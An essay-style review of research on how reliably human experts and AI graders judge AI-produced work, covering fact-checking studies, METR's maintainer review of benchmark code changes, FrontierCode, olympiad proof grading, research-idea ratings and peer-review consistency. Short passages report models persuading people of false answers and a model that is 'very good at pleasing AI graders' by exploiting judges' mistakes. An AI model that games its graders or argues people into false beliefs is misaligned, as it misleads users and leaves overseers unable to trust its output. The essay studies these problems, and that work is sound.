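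People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and each one a person verifies can make the conclusion seem more likely to be correct.

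Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and also scored 73% overall. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The scores of those who had seen GPT-4's answers clustered near its own 75%, which suggests that many of them mostly repeated its answers. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, but ten people are too few to be sure.

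The study changed both the time and the access to sources, so it cannot show the effect of time alone. It does show that judges who have already seen the AI's answer may not judge independently, even with 20 minutes and a web browser.

### Evidence without a verdict

The solution may be to show judges what the AI found but not what it concluded. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested this on sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged about 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a typical person about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure of its verdict, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people working alone averaged 69.3%.

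The researchers then gave different groups of people different parts of the AI's work on these sentences. Search results and selected quotations raised people's accuracy to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when the verdict was wrong, the evidence did no detectable harm (accuracy was 61.5% without it and 64.0% with it).

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided judges when it was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out. Showing arguments for both verdicts avoided the harm but gave no benefit, perhaps because people ignored them.

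Accuracy over the whole set was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and several people with access to the evidence voted on the rest. But after more practice, unaided people had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set. The evidence no longer helped people on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall.

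AI-written critiques can help when they come with evidence. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. Among these claims, the researchers hid some they knew to be true and four times as many that contained an error they had inserted. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

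The specialists would have scored higher, at 80%, by rejecting every claim. They caught between 51% of the errors, if they accepted all the true claims, and 76%, if they rejected all of them. An AI agent then challenged verdicts it disagreed with and gave its evidence, and the specialists decided whether to change them. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy reached 90.9%. Some of the improvement may have come from the specialists looking at the claims again. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than those a model makes on its own.

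A person working with an AI critic does not always do better than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. It outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### The gap between checking and producing

These results differ partly because some judges could check the AI's argument and others could not. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They scored 48.5% when they saw only its answer and 72.5% when it also explained its reasoning. LSAT questions contain all the information needed to answer them, so a careful reader can check each step of an explanation, but a reader who doesn't know Lojban can't check a claim about its grammar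 that way.

Some experiments test this gap directly by giving the same questions to different judges. GPQA compared specialists with outsiders, and the mammogram study compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced that improvement.

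Other researchers kept the judge the same and changed the advisers. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues in which a stronger single adviser made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often even when it argued for the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

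The gap also affects whether a judge improves on the AI's own answers. Suppose an AI answers 75 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and a judge spots 40% of its errors but also overrules 16% of its correct answers. The judge corrects 10 errors and introduces 12, so the final score is 73. The same judge would raise a weaker AI's score from 40 to about 58, but lower a stronger AI's score from 95 to about 82. To improve the strongest AI's score while still spotting 40% of its errors, the judge would have to overrule fewer than about 2% of its correct answers. Spotting more errors would raise that limit, but a stronger AI's errors are likely to be harder to spot.

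Wen and colleagues' experiment also shows that the gap can widen even if a model gets no better at its task, because it may still get better at persuading. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were very effective at persuading people of false answers to scientific reasoning questions. When people received outside feedback on whether earlier advice had been right, they took a model's record into account, though far from perfectly. Such feedback lets judges learn when to distrust a model even if they can't find the flaw in its argument, but someone still has to know the right answers to provide it.

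## Expert verdicts compared with tests, proofs and later results

In some fields, evidence other than expert opinion eventually shows whether an answer is right. A program crashes, a proof checker rejects a line, or an experiment produces a result. Researchers can then compare an expert's verdict with that evidence, which tests the expert as well as the model.

### Code that passes its tests but not its review

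Maintainers of open-source software projects decide which proposed changes to merge into the code. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would merge the repairs that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in which OpenAI found many faulty tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, all but 31 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released in September 2025.

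The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes without knowing that people had written them. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR reports two gaps between the tests and the maintainers, 34.9 percentage points before allowing for this and 24.2 afterwards. Together these imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, and that the maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%. To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR divides their merge rate by the rate for human changes:

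23% / 0.68 ≈ 34%.

The tests need no adjustment, because every human change passed them. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment, though the averages suggest a little over 40%.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that all the human changes were good and that maintainers never accept a bad one. If they do accept some bad ones, the adjustment overstates the share of AI changes that are good. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, which METR's method converts to 57%. If, for example, they accept 68% of good changes and 15% of bad ones, the share of good changes is (0.39 − 0.15) / (0.68 − 0.15), or about 45%.

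The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which had been part of their projects for years. That would make the 68% too high and the models look worse than they are.

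For each rejection, maintainers gave one of three main reasons: the change didn't properly fix the reported bug, it broke other code, or it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught the first two kinds of fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more of these basic faults in its work. Maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's changes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although more of Opus's failures were only in code quality. GPT-5 was clearly worse than the Anthropic models on code quality.

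The study cannot show how far two maintainers would have agreed, because no two reviewed the same change. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, but pytest had a single reviewer, who may have been strict. Part of the maintainers' strictness seems to concern final details, since they judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least four fifths of the way to acceptable. The AI changes still fell well short on this looser standard, so strictness about details doesn't explain the gap.

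Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of standard. METR often describes a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests, but about 8 minutes according to the maintainers' verdicts. Both figures are rough because nearly all the tasks are short.

METR does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style faults.

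### Writing down the maintainer's standards

Asking maintainers to review every new model's work would be slow. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that records maintainers' standards in advance. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing criteria that a change must meet before they would merge it.

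A change scores zero if it fails any criterion classed as a blocker. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Software checks most of the criteria that can be tested automatically, such as whether the program works and whether the change touches unrelated files. One check runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code. They must fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code has not detected the bug. An AI judge assesses qualities such as readability.

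In one task, the model has to send every warning message in a program through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will appear on the screen. The maintainer had classed this fault as a blocker, meaning the code can't be accepted until it is fixed.

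Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author must try to write a deliberately bad solution that passes the criteria, and then a good solution that fails them. These precautions are sensible, and maintainers who did not write the criteria could also review the same solutions without seeing the scores.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on more projects than the previous version and has 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, for example whether a model that fixes a reported bug also fixes the same bug elsewhere in the code. The table shows how six models did on both versions.

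| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, up from Fable 5.1's 32.4%, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. A change scores zero if it fails any blocker and at most 100% otherwise, so Fable 5.2 must have met all of the maintainers' essential requirements in at least 49% of its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

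Cognition also found problems in the human work. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had noticed a subtle fault. One of the original changes contained a security vulnerability. METR's maintainers may have been right to reject some of the 47 human changes, in which case the 68% figure reflects the quality of the changes as well as noise in the verdicts.

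### Proofs that experts and machines have graded

A proof is right or wrong whoever reads it, so experts should agree more easily about proofs than about code. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Two graders with olympiad experience marked each proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5%.

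The researchers then had two AI models grade the same proofs. Both gave credit for unjustified steps and overstated scores by a factor of up to 20.

An AI grader agrees with human graders much more closely when it has a reference solution and marking guidelines. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces IMO-Bench, a set of tests modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a grader that is given both. The grader's average marks for 14 models had a correlation of 0.96 with human marks on the easier proofs and 0.93 on the harder ones. In a separate test, AI models sorted 1,000 proofs into four grades without a reference solution or guidelines, and the best model matched the human grade only a little over half the time.

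The missing reference explains some of that difference, and averaging probably explains much of the rest. Suppose a grader's error on a seven-point proof has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for a model's average over 30 proofs is 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. The grader can then rank 14 models of very different ability almost perfectly and still be unreliable on individual proofs.

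Research proofs have no marking guidelines, and often only a few people can judge them. The First Proof challenge was a good test of such verdicts, because its organisers had already proved all ten results and kept their solutions encrypted until after the deadline. OpenAI was initially confident in its proof for the second problem, but withdrew it after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

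Google DeepMind entered a system called Aletheia, which solved six of the problems according to most of the experts who assessed its proofs. They were unanimous about five of these but split on the other, the eighth problem in the set. A written proof always leaves out some steps, and experts can disagree about whether a missing step is routine or a real gap.

Mathematicians had this difficulty long before language models. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a large team then wrote the proof in a formal language that a computer could check. They finished in 2014, and the computer check confirmed the referees' verdict and removed the remaining doubt.

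AI has made this kind of checking much faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It used a team of 1,000 agents, and an earlier attempt with an unreleased Claude model took 11 days, according to Newsbricks.

Experts still have to decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean, a widely used formal language, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A careless statement about differences may therefore be much easier to prove than the intended theorem. In November 2025 an AI system from the company Harmonic produced a machine-checked proof of an easier version of one of Erdős's problems, while a harder version remained open. Checking a statement and its definitions is far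 less work than checking a whole proof, and experts answer such narrow questions well, but no machine can settle whether the theorem is important.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

The quality of a research proposal becomes clear only when someone carries it out. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared proposals from 49 researchers in language processing with proposals from an AI system on the same topics. A model rewrote them all in a uniform style to hide who had written them. In almost 300 blind reviews, 79 experts gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI's ideas seemed slightly less feasible.

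The reviewers barely agreed about individual ideas. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether the second group could tell the first group's top quarter of ideas from its bottom quarter. The second group was right 56.1% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. The average difference in novelty can still be real, because the noise in single reviews largely cancels out over many ideas. However, 37 of the 49 researchers had thought of their idea on the spot, so the AI's ideas were not being compared with the researchers' best work.

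In a second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers assigned ideas at random to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher.

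Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results that reviewers of a paper can see. Reviewers of a paper can also see whether the experiment includes the right comparisons and how much the method costs to run. An unusual proposed idea can score well for novelty before anyone has found out why others had not tried it.

With only 43 projects, it is uncertain whether the human ideas were really better. Expert reviewers scored the papers, so the final scores are still opinions, although better informed ones. The two studies are strong evidence that the first ratings exaggerated the AI's advantage, but much weaker evidence that people have better ideas. The AI system used a model from 2024, so the result is also weak evidence about the ideas of current models.

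### How often experts repeat their verdicts on human work

Experts often disagree about each other's work as much as they do about work done by AI, so disagreement alone does not show that AI's work is unusually hard to judge. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference on AI research, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of these 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

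The committees gave the same verdict on 74% of the papers, mostly rejections. Two committees that accepted papers at random at the same rates would agree on 61%, so the actual committees' agreement beyond chance was (0.74 − 0.61) / 0.39, or about 0.33. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and again about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

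METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their projects had once accepted. They were more consistent than the NeurIPS committees, but the committees had a harder task. A maintainer can merge every good change, while a conference has room for only some of its submissions and has to choose between many of similar quality.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the reviewers' scores with each paper's citation count. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports no correlation for the accepted papers, but some correlation for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. The reviewers may therefore have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Citations also depend on fashion and fame, so they are only a rough measure of a paper's value.

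Political forecasts allow a cleaner comparison, because the event either happens or does not. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports on about 20 years of forecasts by 284 professional commentators and advisers. On average, their forecasts were little better than giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. The forecasters were hardly better in their own field than in others. Events they considered impossible happened about 15% of the time.

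Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers answered precise questions, most of which were resolved within a year. The best volunteers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, stayed well ahead of the others in later years. People can therefore forecast world events with some skill, but the commentators' reputations had been a poor guide to who had that skill, and few commentators had ever tracked how often their own forecasts were right.

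### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposite views of expertise. Kahneman had studied the errors of experts such as stock pickers, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that an expert's intuition can be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues the expert notices are linked to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warn that an expert's confidence does not make up for the lack of either.

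Software meets both conditions in part. A programmer who predicts that a change will work can run it and find out within seconds, so maintainers get plenty of practice at spotting bugs. They learn much more slowly whether code is easy to maintain, because problems may appear years later, for someone else, and they never find out how the changes they rejected would have turned out. By this reasoning, rejections for bugs in METR's study deserve more trust than rejections for poor code quality. Rejections for breaking a project's conventions are an exception, because the maintainers decide what those conventions are.

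Mathematics is about as regular as any subject can be. Feedback on olympiad problems is prompt, since contestants and graders soon see official solutions, but feedback on research proofs can take years, and some errors are never found. Graders don't have to rely on intuition, though, because they can point to the line that fails, as the experts who rejected OpenAI's second proof could. A sense that a proof "looks right" deserves much less trust, particularly when a model has learned to write proofs in the usual style.

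Research ideas have the least predictable outcomes and give reviewers the least feedback. Whether a new method works often depends on details that nobody can foresee, and it may take months to find out. Reviewers seldom hear what became of a proposal, and if they reject it, nobody may ever try it. Si and colleagues found roughly what Kahneman and Klein's account would predict. Reviewers disagreed about individual ideas, and their average preference changed once the results were in.

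The conditions also explain why long experience in a field is not enough to make someone's judgement reliable. Kahneman and Klein note that a professional can be skilled at some tasks and unskilled at others without noticing the boundary. A researcher may be excellent at finding the flaw in a finished experiment but little better than chance at predicting which experiment will succeed. Studies that recruit judges by job title or years of experience can easily miss this difference.

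### Is the gap in the models or in the measurement?

AI may be improving faster at tasks with checkable results than at open-ended ones. If so, results in mathematics and programming contests are a poor guide to how soon AI will do most professional work well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a separate reason for caution. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities does.

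It would not be surprising if models did better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with automatic checks and reward it whenever it succeeds. For an essay or a business plan, they have to use human or AI judges, whose mistakes the model can learn to exploit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as excellent at extremely hard problems, poor at working out what the user wanted, and very good at pleasing AI graders. This is one writer's impression, based partly on other users' comments, but this kind of training might produce that pattern.

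The difference between a model's percentages on two tests means little, even when it is large, because the makers of each test decide how hard it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers. The same model scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0. Kimi K3 scored 26.5 points lower on FrontierCode 2.0 than on version 1.1, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.1 points lower, although neither model had changed.

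Scoring the same work in two ways, as METR did with tests and maintainers' reviews, is more informative. A real gap between the two remains after allowing for noise. The maintainers rejected about 61% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, compared with 32% of the human changes that had passed the same tests. The tests missed faults that were more common in the AI changes than in the human ones, at least for models up to late 2025 working without feedback.

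METR's evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Its figures imply that scores rose by about 28 points a year when judged by the tests and 18 when judged by the maintainers' adjusted verdicts. The difference of 9.6 points has a standard error of 5.5. With only the leading models of their time included, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

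The gap in percentage points can also grow without the models' work getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 58% of the changes that pass the tests. The gap is then 17 points for a model that passes 40% of the tests and 25 points for a better model that passes 60%.

Experts' errors alone can widen the gap between test scores and expert verdicts as a model improves. Suppose a model's share of acceptable work rises from 60% to 90%, and a perfect test measures this rise. An expert who is right 70% of the time about both good and bad work would accept 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% at first and 66% later. The test score rises by 30 points and the expert's acceptance rate by 12, so the gap between them grows from 6 points to 24.

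This effect should be strongest where experts disagree most, as they do about research ideas. A model could get much better at proposing research while its ratings barely changed. It could also get better ratings without better ideas, by learning what reviewers find exciting. Researchers would have to carry out the ideas to tell whether they had improved.

Records of how people use AI at work avoid some of these problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in messy real work because automatic scoring favours tidy tasks. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, which show that the length of tasks its models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied. This supports Naam's argument, but employees choose which tasks to give a model. They may give it harder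 and vaguer ones as it improves, which would hold down its success rate.

The best evidence therefore indicates that the models account for part of the gap, at least in software, but does not establish that the gap is widening. To find out, researchers could repeat METR's study each year with new tasks and include changes from earlier models and from people in every round. At least two maintainers would review each change without knowing its source. Researchers could check whether maintainers had become stricter by comparing their verdicts on the old changes from year to year. The agents should also have a chance to revise their work after a first review, since human contributors usually get their changes accepted that way.
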